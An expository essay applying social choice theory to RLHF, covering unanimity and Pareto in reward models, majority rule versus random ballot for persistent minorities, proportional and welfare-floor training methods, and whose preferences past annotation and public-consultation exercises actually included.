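Because a reward model scores text that nobody has compared, *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* restates unanimity for the whole space of responses and the whole population from which annotators come. Suppose person i's value for a response a is θᵢ · a, where a is the response's list of features and θᵢ is the person's list of weights. A reward function f is ε-unanimous if, whenever everyone in the population prefers a to b by more than ε,

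f(a) − f(b) > ε.

With ε = 0, this is ordinary unanimity, extended to unseen responses and people. A larger ε allows reversals of tiny preferences. In one example, the six prefer the near-copy of the short answer by only 0.0005, so ε = 0.001 allows that reversal. In the other, everyone prefers the summary by 1, so giving it a lower reward violates the condition even with ε = 0.5. When ε is above zero, the condition also depends on the scale of f, because shrinking all rewards can cause a violation without changing their order.

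Nobody can confirm unanimity in a population by asking ten annotators. If 5 percent of people prefer the other response, ten people drawn at random will all agree about 60 percent of the time. The Pareto condition also protects very little, because a single dissenter among millions stops it from applying to that pair. Hollender and Kraiczy think that unanimity matters more when written principles take the place of voters. A response might well be more helpful, more honest and more harmless than another, and it would be strange to give it a lower reward.

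### Repairs and their results

More flexible rewards don't guarantee unanimity either. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for simple neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width above one and limited parameters. For polynomials of degree k, their proof uses k(k + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. All but two of these are contested, and the contested responses determine the best-fitting polynomial almost completely. The other two are very close together, and the polynomial rises towards one of them although everyone prefers the other. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that deeper networks and transformers have the same weakness. The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur.

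They also prove that the right data can restore Pareto for linear rewards. The comparisons must cover every direction in the space of features equally, and the two responses in each pair must be the same distance apart. With such data, if the fitted weights went against something that everyone wanted, turning the weights towards it would reduce every annotator's loss, so they couldn't have been the best fit. The guarantee also covers responses that nobody has compared. A developer can equalise the distances by rescaling the feature differences, but equal coverage may require new data. Pareto can still fail if the directions are uniform but the distances vary. Even with ideal data, the fitted reward may contradict the majority on some pairs when another linear reward would agree with the majority on all of them.

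Ge and colleagues had proposed a different repair, which replaces loss minimisation with a rule that builds a ranking from the top down. The rule favours responses that win many majority contests, as long as a linear reward can produce the ranking without reversing a unanimous preference. If no linear reward respects every unanimous preference, the method can't even fill first place.

Nasipuri and colleagues' method always returns an answer. It adds an individual adjustment to each response's linear reward and looks for the smallest total adjustment that satisfies all unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as the procedure can keep without a cycle. The adjustments can't help with new responses, so a second version also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong.

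Both versions were tested on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements for groups of people to discuss. In each group, five people ranked four statements. A typical trial combined 500 of these votes, with 2,000 statements and 768 features. The table shows how often the linear part alone reversed people's preferences.

| Method | Unanimous preferences | Other majority preferences | All of these |
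|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry fit | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Smallest adjustments | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Adjustments with a penalty for errors | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

The ordinary fit reversed about one unanimous preference in 45, much less often than it conflicted with majorities. The new methods reduced both kinds of error. But Nasipuri and colleagues counted errors on the same preferences they had used for fitting, so the results don't show how well the rewards would rank new statements. The difference between the two new methods on unanimous preferences is small compared with the variation between trials.

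### Rights against unanimous preferences

These repairs assume that a unanimous preference should always prevail. Sen's 1970 theorem challenges this assumption by showing that Pareto can conflict with people's rights over their own private choices.

Suppose a subscription lets a chatbot give romantic advice to at most one of two adult siblings, Ana and Ben. Ana thinks neither of them should get the advice, but she would rather take it herself than let her trusting brother follow it. Ben thinks the advice is useful and that Ana needs it more than he does.

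| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Nobody | Ana | Ben |
| Ben | Ana | Ben | Nobody |

If Ana may decide between getting the coach herself and nobody getting the coach, "nobody" must rank above "Ana". If Ben has the same right, "Ben" must rank above "nobody". Both siblings prefer "Ana" to "Ben", so Pareto requires "Ana" to rank above "Ben". Every outcome ranks below another, so the rule cannot choose any of them.

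If the siblings simply use their rights, Ana declines the coach and Ben accepts it, although both would have preferred Ana to have it. This doesn't seem disrespectful to either of them, because each has decided about their own life. One could reply that they should make a deal in which Ana accepts the coach if Ben goes without. But Ana would then have a reason to stop listening to it, and someone would have to hold her to the deal.

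Dworkin's distinction between personal and external preferences suggests a better answer. The siblings agree on "Ana" over "Ben" partly because of what each wants for the other. A rule that ignores these external preferences has no unanimous preference to follow. This weakens Pareto, since a developer has to know why people agree before giving their agreement any authority. Unanimity is a much stronger reason to choose an option when the choice concerns something the group shares, such as the wording of an answer that all of them will read.

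### Agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016), the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin described another kind of agreement that deserves little weight. People can agree on a choice because their disagreements about the facts and about the goal cancel out.

Suppose users ask a chatbot about a proposed charge for driving into the city centre, and two annotators compare a detailed answer with a short one. The first supports the charge and is 90 percent sure the details will win people over. The second opposes it and is 90 percent sure the details will put people off. Each gains 1 if public opinion moves their way and loses 1 if it moves the other way. The short answer has no effect on opinion. Both expect the detailed answer to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to them, so both choose it.

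The two annotators can't both be right about whether the details increase support. If the true probability that they do is p, the detailed answer is worth 2p − 1 to the first annotator and 1 − 2p to the second. One value is positive only if the other is negative, so no single belief about the facts would lead both annotators to prefer the detailed answer. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that the answer serves them both. Harsanyi's theorem avoids this problem because it assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities.

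Some economists have therefore proposed applying Pareto only where people agree about the relevant probabilities. One objection is that adults are entitled to act on their own beliefs even when others think they are wrong, as two people do when they bet against each other. This is a good reason to let them bet, but the annotators are choosing an answer for everyone who asks about the charge. A pair of matching marks also looks the same whether the annotators share a goal or expect opposite effects, so the developer would have to ask them what effect they expect the answer to have. If the developer showed them reliable evidence of how earlier readers had reacted, one of the two would probably switch to the short answer.

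## Permanent minorities and proportional influence

Most prompts divide people, so someone has to lose, and it matters whether the same people lose every time. Suppose 100 people compare two responses to each of 100 prompts, and the same 60 always prefer the blunt response while the other 40 prefer the gentle one. Majority rule selects the blunt response 100 times, so the 40 never get their way. Random ballot, which draws one person at random for each prompt and selects the response that person prefers, selects the gentle response about 40 times, usually between 30 and 50.

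Both rules are anonymous and neutral, and May's theorem doesn't rule out a lottery. His conditions also apply to one decision at a time, so a rule can meet them even if the people who lose today also lost the last 99 decisions.

It matters that the developer draws a new ballot for each prompt. If the developer drew one ballot and followed it on all 100 prompts, the 40 would still get 40 prompts on average, but any single draw would give them either all 100 or none.

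### The case for majority rule

Suppose each prompt still divides people 60 to 40, but chance decides who is on which side. The table shows how many of the 100 prompts a person can expect to go their way.

| Sides | Person | Majority rule | Random ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change at random | Everyone | 60 | 52 |
| Always the same | Each of the 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Always the same | Each of the 40 | 0 | 40 |

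When people change sides between decisions, majority rule is better for everyone than random ballot. A person who is on the larger side 60 percent of the time wins 60 percent of the time under majority rule. Under random ballot, they win 60 percent of the time when they are on the larger side and 40 percent of the time when they are on the smaller side, which is 52 percent overall (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52).

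In *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, Taylor (1969) proved a general result of this kind that the political scientist Douglas Rae had proposed. The Rae–Taylor theorem concerns someone who has to choose a voting rule before knowing what the group will vote on. The theorem has these standard assumptions:

- The person wants the group's decisions to match their own votes as often as possible, and every decision matters equally.
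- Everyone has the same probability of supporting a proposal.
- People vote independently, so nobody belongs to a fixed bloc.

Under these assumptions, majority rule gives each person the best chance of getting their way. If s of n people support a proposal, adopting it satisfies s/n of them and rejecting it satisfies the rest. Majority rule always picks the option that satisfies the larger share. Because everyone is equally likely to be among the supporters, each person's chance of being satisfied equals that share. For five people, each equally likely to vote either way, the chance is 69 percent under majority rule and 60 percent under random ballot.

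With fixed blocs, the average is still 60 prompts won under majority rule and 52 under random ballot, but it no longer describes anyone's situation. Someone who didn't know which bloc they would join, and cared only about their expected number of wins, would still choose majority rule and accept a 40 percent risk of never winning. But the people who end up in the minority never agreed to take that risk, and they can fairly ask why they should be bound by it.

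Whether people's preferences are independent can matter even before they know which side they are on. *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* (Schmitz and Tröger, 2010) finds that majority rule is best for everyone in many settings where all people and both options are in symmetrical positions. When preferences are correlated, however, another rule that rewards honest voting can be better for everyone. For example, if whoever is in the 40 always cares twice as much about the result as the others, everyone does better in expectation under random ballot.

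In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that majority rule respects people by taking their disagreements seriously and not requiring anyone to play down a sincere opinion for the sake of consensus. He also argues that it gives each person's view the greatest weight compatible with equal weight for everyone else's. This defense does not depend on how often each person is on the winning side.

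Whether majority rule gives each person the greatest equal weight depends on how the others vote. If the other 99 people vote at random, changing one vote shifts a response's chance of winning by about 8 percentage points under majority rule, with ties broken by a coin toss, and by 1 point under random ballot. With the fixed blocs, changing one vote has no effect under majority rule, because it can't overturn 60 to 40, but it still shifts the chance by 1 point under random ballot. Waldron's claim, like the Rae–Taylor theorem, therefore supports majority rule best when people don't know in advance how the others will vote.

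### The case for giving minorities a share

In *The Constitution of Equality*, Thomas Christiano treats persistent minorities as a limit on the authority of democratic decisions. People who lose almost every vote live in a society shaped by other people's judgments, and they can see that it doesn't advance their interests equally. He distinguishes this from tyranny, because a majority can sincerely try to treat a minority well and still impose its own idea of what that requires.

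Abizadeh (2021) goes further in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, arguing that majoritarianism conflicts with political equality itself. In his view, majoritarians misunderstand power because they leave out the power of numbers. Suppose 100 people are split into blocs of 60 and 40 that always vote against each other. Each person is equally likely to cast the deciding vote if everyone else votes at random. When the blocs vote as they always do, however, nobody's vote is decisive, since any one of the 60 could switch sides without changing the result. Yet the 60 together get everything they want. If we treat power only as individual decisiveness, we can't explain why the 40 are worse placed. Abizadeh concludes that institutions which restrain majorities, such as federalism, don't necessarily make a society less democratic.

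A majoritarian can answer that the 60 have no privilege and are just lucky that others agree with them. If 11 of them changed their minds, the 40 would become the majority. This is a good answer where people can persuade each other, but it is much weaker when the division follows something like religion or native language. Annotators who mark responses alone also cannot persuade anyone, and the 40 cannot trade votes because the 60 never need their help.

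Random ballot gives the 40 a share without identifying them as a group. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff objected that it doesn't give every citizen an equal chance of getting their way, since the larger side is more likely to win. Saunders (2006) replies that treating each person equally gives groups chances in proportion to their size. To give the two sides equal chances, the developer would have to toss a coin for each prompt. Each of the 40 would then account for 1.25 percentage points of their side's chance, and each of the 60 for only 0.83.

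Majoritarians have two better objections. The first is that proportional influence is attractive only when people disagree about values or taste. If the prompts are arithmetic questions and the 40 all make the same mistake, giving them 40 wrong answers does them no good. The second is that random ballot gives power even to very small groups. If one person in 100 wants a chatbot to insult its users, and users send a million similar prompts, about 10,000 of the responses will be insults. The developer could exclude insults in advance, but would then be deciding which minorities deserve a share of influence.

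Random ballot can be worse for everyone than an available alternative. Suppose a third response, a compromise, states the criticism clearly but kindly. Everyone values it at 0.8, their own side's favourite at 1 and the other side's favourite at 0. Random ballot never selects the compromise because nobody ranks it first. The 60 expect 0.6 from the lottery and the 40 expect 0.4, so all 100 would prefer the compromise. Majority rule doesn't select the compromise either, but it gives the 60 their favourite, which they prefer.

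A developer can also choose a rule between these two. *Combining Lotteries and Voting* (Saunders 2011) compares random ballot with Claudio López-Guerra's proposal that only a random sample of citizens deliberate and vote. If five of the 100 people vote on each prompt and the majority of the five decides, the 40 can expect to win about 31 of the 100 prompts. Developers collect labels in a similar way, with a few annotators for each prompt. But a reward model that generalises across prompts can learn from the other 69 labels that people prefer bluntness, and strong training can then make the gentle response rare on all prompts.

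### Why Nash learning sides with the majority

Nash learning from human feedback might seem to offer the 40 more, since it can produce a mix of responses. It looks for the policy, meaning a set of probabilities for the possible responses, that does best against its most successful rival:

choose π to maximise the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers a response from policy π to one from policy π′. Suppose π gives the blunt response with probability p and π′ gives it with probability q. If 60 percent of people prefer the blunt response, then

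P(π ≻ π′) = 0.5 + 0.1 · (p − q).

A higher p is better whatever the rival does, so the best policy sets p = 1. A policy that mixes the responses 60 to 40 would lose to a rival that is always blunt, 46 percent to 54 percent.

The same holds with more responses. If one response beats every other by majority, a policy that sometimes gives another response loses to a rival that always gives the favourite. The two tie when both give the favourite, and the rival wins more than half the time when they differ. Voting theorists already knew the solution as a maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues explain that it mixes responses when the majority preferences form a cycle. Such a mix doesn't reflect how many people support each response, as a table below illustrates.

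In practice, developers add a penalty for moving away from the base model. Suppose the base model gives each response half the time. With a penalty weight of 0.1, Nash learning gives the blunt response 73 percent of the time, and with a weight of 0.02, 99 percent. The 40 may therefore keep some influence, but how much depends on the penalty's weight and on how often the base model gives each response. Stronger training again favours the majority, an effect that Halpern and colleagues call preference collapse.

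### Training in proportion to support

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a method that gives minorities a share by design. Let w(y) be the fraction of people who rank response y first, and let p(y) be the probability that the trained model gives y. Their axiom of population-proportional alignment requires

p(y) ≥ α · w(y) for every response y,

where α can depend on the profile but must be above zero and at most 1. With α = 1, every response appears exactly as often as people rank it first. Majority rule violates the axiom for every α, because it gives the response that 40 percent of people prefer a probability of zero. No rule can satisfy this axiom and also always select a response that beats all others by majority.

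A second axiom, population-bounded manipulability, limits what a group can gain by misreporting. If only the people who rank y first change their reports, the new probability of y must satisfy

p(y) ≤ c · w(y) + (1 − c),

for some fixed c above zero. A group can then make its favourite certain only if it includes everyone. Random ballot satisfies both axioms perfectly, with α = 1 and c = 1.

However, a developer who knows only how each pair of responses divides people can't always carry out random ballot. Suppose half the people rank three responses a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if half ranked them b, a, c and the other half c, a, b. The pairwise data are identical, but random ballot should choose a half the time in the first population and never in the second.

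Kim and colleagues therefore work with upper limits. Let u(y) be the smallest share that y gets against any single rival. Everyone who ranks y first prefers it to that rival, so w(y) can't exceed u(y). Their algorithm then sets

p(y) = u(y) / (sum of u over all responses).

With two responses, the method reproduces the 60–40 split exactly, and it still does when the ten annotators have a refusal as a third option. The lowest shares are 0.6 for the candid answer, 0.4 for the cautious answer and 0 for the refusal, which match the shares of annotators who rank each first. The method differs from Nash learning in the example of the nine people whose majority preferences form a cycle.

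| Response | Ranked first by | Nash learning | Proportional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 44% | 33% | 44% |
| b | 22% | 11% | 22% |
| c | 33% | 56% | 33% |

The method isn't always this accurate. When people split evenly between every pair of three responses, it gives each response a third, so one that half the people rank first gets only two thirds of its proportional share. Kim and colleagues prove that p(y) is always at least w(y) divided by the sum of the upper limits, which a developer can calculate from the data. They also prove that the method satisfies monotonicity, Pareto and the manipulation axiom with c = ½. The manipulation guarantee is weak on its own, since it would allow a group of 40 percent to reach 70 percent by misreporting, although the bound is often tighter in particular cases.

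A developer who wants to move back towards majority rule can multiply each u(y) by e^(k·u(y)) before dividing by the sum. With k = 0, the result is proportional. With k = 10, the 40 would get about 8 of the 100 prompts. As k grows, the method approaches Minimax, which follows the majority whenever one response beats all the others.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, drawing 100,000 comparisons in each of 50 trials. They also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on questions about favourite colours, with 1,000 simulated evaluators, and on general prompts for which GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons. The win rate in the table is how often people would prefer the method's choice to a random film or to the original model's response. The last column gives the largest α that the result satisfies.

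| Task | Method | Win rate | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Standard RLHF | 78% | 0 |
| Films | Nash learning | 77% | 0 |
| Films | Proportional (k = 0) | 60% | 0.49 |
| Colours | Direct preference optimisation | 86% | 0.00 |
| Colours | Proportional (k = 0) | 62% | 0.09 |
| Level of expertise | Direct preference optimisation | 77% | 0.13 |
| Level of expertise | Proportional (k = 0) | 76% | 0.14 |
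| Style | Direct preference optimisation | 85% | 0.38 |
| Style | Proportional (k = 0) | 84% | 0.50 |

Win rate is a majoritarian measure, so the lower win rates aren't a separate defect. In the 60–40 case, always giving the blunt response beats a random choice 55 percent of the time, while a proportional mix beats it only 51 percent of the time. The new method also made misreporting less useful. On the film data, misreporting raised the probability of a group's favourite by 6.1 percentage points on average under standard RLHF, 1.2 points under Nash learning, and less than 0.1 points under the new method with k = 1.

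The language-model results are much less convincing. Even with k = 0, at least one colour appeared only 9 percent as often as its support warranted. On the expertise prompts the two methods barely differed, and Kim and colleagues think errors in GPT-4.1's classification of the responses partly hid the effect. None of these tests used a real minority of annotators. The proportionality axiom depends only on first choices, so a rule can satisfy it perfectly yet never select the compromise that everyone values at 0.8.

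### Floors on individual welfare

Another way to protect minorities is to guarantee each person a minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on the Community Alignment dataset, which contains more than 200,000 comparisons of chatbot responses by over 3,000 annotators in five countries. They kept the 2,387 annotators with at least 20 comparisons each, described the responses by 15 features, and estimated how much each person valued each feature. They then calculated how well everyone would do under four methods:

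- the model that maximises average welfare;
- pooled training, which acts like a randomly drawn labeller;
- a random ballot with equal chances, built into a single model;
- the model that maximises average welfare while keeping everyone above a chosen floor.

They measured welfare against a model that picks between two responses at random, so a person with negative welfare would do better with coin tosses. Under each of the first three methods, some annotators had negative welfare because the model mostly chose against their preferences. In this sense, random ballot would harm all 40 people in the permanent minority, because they would get their preferred response on 40 prompts, while coin tosses would give it to them on 50.

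Random ballot lost 26 percent of the highest achievable average welfare. When people's choices were almost fully consistent, it also produced the smallest differences between individuals. The loss grows as people divide more evenly. In this dataset, the average gap between the two sides was 60 percentage points, as in an 80–20 split. In data on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, the gap was 41 points and the loss was 42 percent. In the 60–40 case, the average person's wins above the coin-toss level fall from 10 to 2, a loss of 80 percent.

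The floors kept everyone at or above the chosen level. Average welfare fell as the floor rose towards zero. Wojtowicz and colleagues show this decline in charts without giving a figure, but they report that a small number of people caused most of it. Removing one of these people from the data would make everyone else better off.

In the 60–40 case, the model that maximises the average without a floor is always blunt, and people win 60 prompts on average. If everyone must win at least 40, the average falls to 52. If everyone must do at least as well as they would with coin tosses, each side gets 50 prompts and the average is 50. If 99 people always disagree with one person, the coin-toss floor still requires a 50–50 split, and the average falls from 99 prompts to 50.

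Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor works by adding weight. The model maximises a weighted sum of people's welfare in which person n has the weight

wₙ + ηₙ,

where wₙ is the ordinary weight and ηₙ is positive only for people whom the floor is holding up. With either floor in the 60–40 case, each of the 40 counts one and a half times as much as each of the 60. The lone dissenter counts 99 times as much as anyone else.

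Setting a floor for the minority doesn't violate anonymity. If one of the 40 swaps preferences with one of the 60, the extra weight moves with the preferences and the model stays the same. Anonymity would fail if the developer set a higher floor for a named person, or for members of a particular group whatever they prefer. So an anonymous rule can give people very unequal weights, as long as the weights depend on what they prefer and not on who they are. The argument from equality is therefore wrong to treat anonymity as a ban on unequal weights.

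Whether a floor is consistent with equality depends on what it protects. If the floor marks serious harm, such as a hospital stay, extra weight for the people at risk is a reasonable form of equal concern. Giving one person half of all decisions because they dislike a blunt tone is much harder to justify. A better general floor, which Wojtowicz and colleagues include among their options, is what each person would get from random ballot. The lone dissenter is then entitled to one prompt and the other 40 people to 40 prompts. If a compromise worth 0.8 to everyone is available, the model can choose it, because everyone does better than in the lottery. This floor guarantees each person the value of an equal chance while letting the model avoid the waste of an actual lottery.

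Any floor requires the developer to know who would fall below it. Wojtowicz and colleagues had about 57 comparisons per person, and their estimated preferences correctly predicted 74.5 percent of the choices they had held back for testing. When they allowed for more complicated preferences, their new estimates of individual welfare correlated at 0.79 with the old ones. A developer would therefore give some people extra weight by mistake and miss others who needed it. Annotators who understood the system would also have a reason to exaggerate their objections, which they don't have under random ballot.

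## Choices made before any axiom applies

All 100 people in the example of the permanent minority had a vote, including the 40 who always lost. But most of the people a chatbot affects have no vote because no developer asked them, and leaving them out doesn't violate the axioms.

### One rule and two pools

Suppose tenants and landlords in a town ask a chatbot who pays for a worn carpet. It could start with the charges a tenant can refuse or with those a landlord can make. Of the town's 1,000 adults, 700 prefer the first answer and 300 prefer the second. One developer recruits ten annotators on a website for people looking for rooms, and another recruits ten at a property fair. Each developer adopts the answer that most of its own annotators prefer.

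| Pool | Prefer the tenant's answer | Prefer the landlord's answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 9 | 1 | Tenant's |
| Property fair | 2 | 8 | Landlord's |

Majority rule satisfies anonymity, neutrality and Pareto, yet it can give opposite results depending on whose feedback is pooled. Anonymity requires only that the result stay the same when people in the pool exchange preferences, so no choice of pool can violate it. Neutrality concerns only the names of the options, and Pareto applies whenever everyone in the pool agrees.

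This leaves a developer much freedom. If k people in a population prefer an answer, the developer can assemble a pool of 2k − 1 people in which that answer wins by one vote. In the town, 599 of the 1,000 adults could take part and still choose the landlord's answer, which 70 percent of the town rejects. If the developer recruits only the 300 people who prefer that answer, Pareto requires it to win.

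Recruitment can reverse majorities in real data too. In a survey of 51,993 Americans by Anthropic (2026), which develops the chatbot Claude, 62 percent of those who never use AI at work worried about becoming mentally dependent on it, compared with 46 percent of those who use it at work every day. A developer who polled only the daily users would find a majority that isn't worried.

Following the majority of ten annotators violates anonymity if the profile lists the whole town, but someone must first decide that the profile should list the whole town. Dahl made a similar point against the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought that every people may decide for itself who belongs to it. Dahl objected that this view would let a ruling party call itself democratic because its members vote as equals, even if everyone else has to obey them.

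### Axioms for changing electorates

Some axioms compare different groups of voters. Consistency requires that if two separate groups choose the same option, they also choose it when they vote together. The mathematician Peyton Young proved in 1975 that the scoring rules, such as Borda and plurality, which give points for each place in a ranking, are the only rules that satisfy consistency, anonymity, neutrality and a technical condition. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* adapts consistency to reward models by requiring that if every sufficiently large subset of the population would give one response a clearly higher reward than another, the whole population would too.

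These conditions are useful when groups agree, but the town's two pools disagree, so consistency does not restrict the result of combining them. Together, the two pools of ten favour the tenant's answer by 11 to 9. If the second developer had recruited 20 people at the fair, split in the same proportions, the landlord's answer would have won by 17 to 13.

Participation and positive involvement also compare a pool of people with a larger one, but they only concern how the result changes when a particular person joins. A rule can satisfy both axioms even if the developer never invites that person. Because these axioms apply to every set of people, they don't determine who belongs in the pool. That would require a principle that assigns a set of people to each decision.

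### The all-affected principle

The best-known rule for deciding whom to include is the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. In *After the Revolution?* (1970), Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion available, though less convincing than it first appears. It explains why the fair is a bad place to recruit a pool for the question about carpets, since tenants also have to live with the answer. It also covers people who never use the chatbot, such as the former partner whose phone someone wants to track.

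One difficulty is that who is affected may depend on what is decided. If a chatbot helps a landlord evict a tenant, it also affects the next tenant, who would not otherwise have moved in. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin concluded that the principle must include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. For a chatbot with users worldwide, that could include almost everybody, and perhaps people not yet born.

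The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it can also include people who should have none. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice matters greatly to each of them, but they have no right to vote on it. A developer who accepts this needs an account of which decisions are private, as well as a list of the people affected.

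A narrower alternative includes only people who are subject to a decision, as citizens are subject to laws. One could argue that a developer doesn't govern its users, because they can often switch to another chatbot. But this argument doesn't apply to the former partner, who can't escape the tracking by choosing a different product.

Weighting votes by stakes, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose, makes the exact boundary less important. If a million people each have a millionth as much at stake as one tenant, their combined weight equals that tenant's, whereas with equal votes they would outvote the tenant. But weighting requires the developer to estimate a million tiny stakes, and small errors could easily add up to more than the tenant's weight.

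### Inclusion: whom developers have asked

Dahl's criterion of inclusion requires that a democratic association give full membership to nearly all the adults who are subject to its decisions. Early annotation projects didn't try to meet anything like this standard. In 2022, OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models on the judgments of about 40 contractors. Ouyang and colleagues report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that OpenAI hired these contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after testing how often applicants' judgments matched those of its own researchers.

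Rejecting applicants who disagree with the researchers is reasonable if it detects carelessness, but on a question of values it removes dissenters before anyone counts a preference. Even after Ouyang and colleagues screened their labellers this way, two labellers agreed on only about 73 percent of comparisons. The researchers acknowledged that the labellers, most of them English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, didn't represent everyone the models would affect.

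Later datasets include more people. PRISM (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) collected the judgments of 1,500 people born in 75 countries, though 99 percent of the comparisons were in English. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta and its partners built the Community Alignment dataset, on which Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their welfare floors. The dataset's 3,603 annotators, hired through a labelling platform in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, earned 28 to 90 dollars an hour, depending on education and country. Two thirds of the dataset's comparisons are not in English.

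Within Community Alignment, 2,215 annotators form subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Zhang and colleagues avoid calling these subsets representative, because they don't match each country's population on education or region. Even a balanced pool of workers on a labelling platform may differ from the public in ways these categories don't measure, such as how much free time they have.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a more direct attempt to consult the public about the Model Spec, the document in which the company states how its models should behave. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants could explain their choices in their own language but had to be able to read English. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, where the official language is French and few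 people read English, so the requirement excluded most of the women the question concerned.

### Effective participation

For Dahl, people participate effectively if they have adequate and equal opportunities to raise questions and give reasons, as well as to express a preference. An annotator who can only mark one of two answers has almost none of these opportunities. Community Alignment improves on this by including written reasons for 44 percent of comparisons, but the reasons go to researchers, not to other annotators.

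*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. According to Anthropic, participants could propose principles on the online platform Polis as well as vote on other people's. A ground-floor member of the housing cooperative could have used such a process to raise the problem of the damp walls with everyone else, although nobody would have had to respond.

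*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI study in which participants rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer to each prompt, on a scale from −10 to 10. Participants could also add and rate their own criteria, but other participants never saw these, so only the person who wrote a criterion rated it.

The full version of CoVal then gives each criterion a weight of

average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4).

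If one participant adds a criterion and rates it 10, its weight is 10 × 1 = 10. If 16 people give a ready-made criterion an average rating of 5, its weight is 5 × 2 = 10. One participant can therefore count as much as 16 others, but only by adding a criterion. The formula does not depend on anyone's name, but letting participants add criteria favours those with the time and confidence to do so.

A shorter version keeps about four criteria per prompt. It favours criteria that have high average ratings and don't conflict with one another, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views in the pool. In the Senegal example, some participants wanted the answer to avoid religious commentary and others wanted it to explain the Islamic context, but the shorter version included neither request.

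The criteria describe the group better than its individual members. In a later test, scores from either version predicted which of two answers an individual would prefer a little over 60 percent of the time, and matched the crowd's average ranking of a pair about 75 percent of the time.

### Enlightened understanding

Dahl also asks whether people have adequate and equal opportunities to find out which choice they would favour if they understood the issue. Annotators usually receive training in the task. Meta's annotators, for example, completed a training phase and had to pass attention tests. This makes their answers more reliable, but they don't learn from it how a model trained on those answers will affect other people.

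Instructions can also change what a labeller's choice means. For most of the InstructGPT training data, OpenAI told labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness, then reversed this priority for the final evaluations. A labeller following these instructions could choose one answer in training and the other in evaluation without changing any opinion. These comparisons partly record the developer's standard, so weighting labellers equally doesn't give their own preferences equal weight.

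OpenAI's 2025 study asked participants for their own preferences, but OpenAI acknowledged that participants judged each behaviour in isolation. For example, someone could approve of erotic content without considering how a model would protect children. They might well reverse that choice after hearing how hard it is to check users' ages, and the developer would learn this only by asking again.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), a study by the Meaning Alignment Institute, tried to collect more considered judgments. A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about three divisive prompts, including one about a user who asks for advice about abortion. The participants then compared the values behind people's answers and said which were wiser in the given situation. The resulting "moral graph" links values according to these judgments, so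 a value can rank highly even if few people began with it.

Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* states that OpenAI funded the work and that the researchers chose the 500 participants to represent the US population. Of these participants, 89 percent thought the result was fair. This is encouraging because Americans disagree so much about abortion, but it doesn't show that people outside the study would accept the result. Advice about abortion also affects people in countries with different laws, who had no part in the study.

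### Control of the agenda

The table compares who chose the questions in these exercises and who decided what to do with the answers.

| Exercise | People consulted | Who chose the questions | Who could overrule the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | About 40 | OpenAI, mostly from customers' prompts | OpenAI |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 | The organisers, with additions by participants | Anthropic |
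| PRISM, 2024 | 1,500 | Mostly participants | Any developer using the data |
| Moral graph, 2024 | 500 | The researchers | Any developer using the graph |
| Community Alignment, 2025 | 3,603 | Researchers and annotators | Any developer using the data |
| Model Spec study, 2025 | About 1,000 | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's public survey, 2025 | 51,993 | Anthropic | Anthropic |

The people consulted in these exercises could not force a developer to change a model. Dahl holds that members have final control of the agenda only if they decide which matters come up for decision and how. By that standard, even the participants who proposed their own principles were only advisers.

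When Anthropic described Collective Constitutional AI, it acknowledged that developers have an "outsized role" in choosing a model's values. Huang and colleagues trained a model on the public's principles and found that it showed less bias across nine social dimensions while performing equally well on other tasks. Anthropic later used one principle from the project, about respect for disability rights, in the constitution for Claude 3, but the participants had no power to require the others.

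OpenAI adopted some of the changes proposed in its 2025 study, deferred others and set the rest aside as unfeasible or contrary to its principles. The company said that it was less likely to accept changes to the rules with the most authority, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override all others. OpenAI also didn't check with participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

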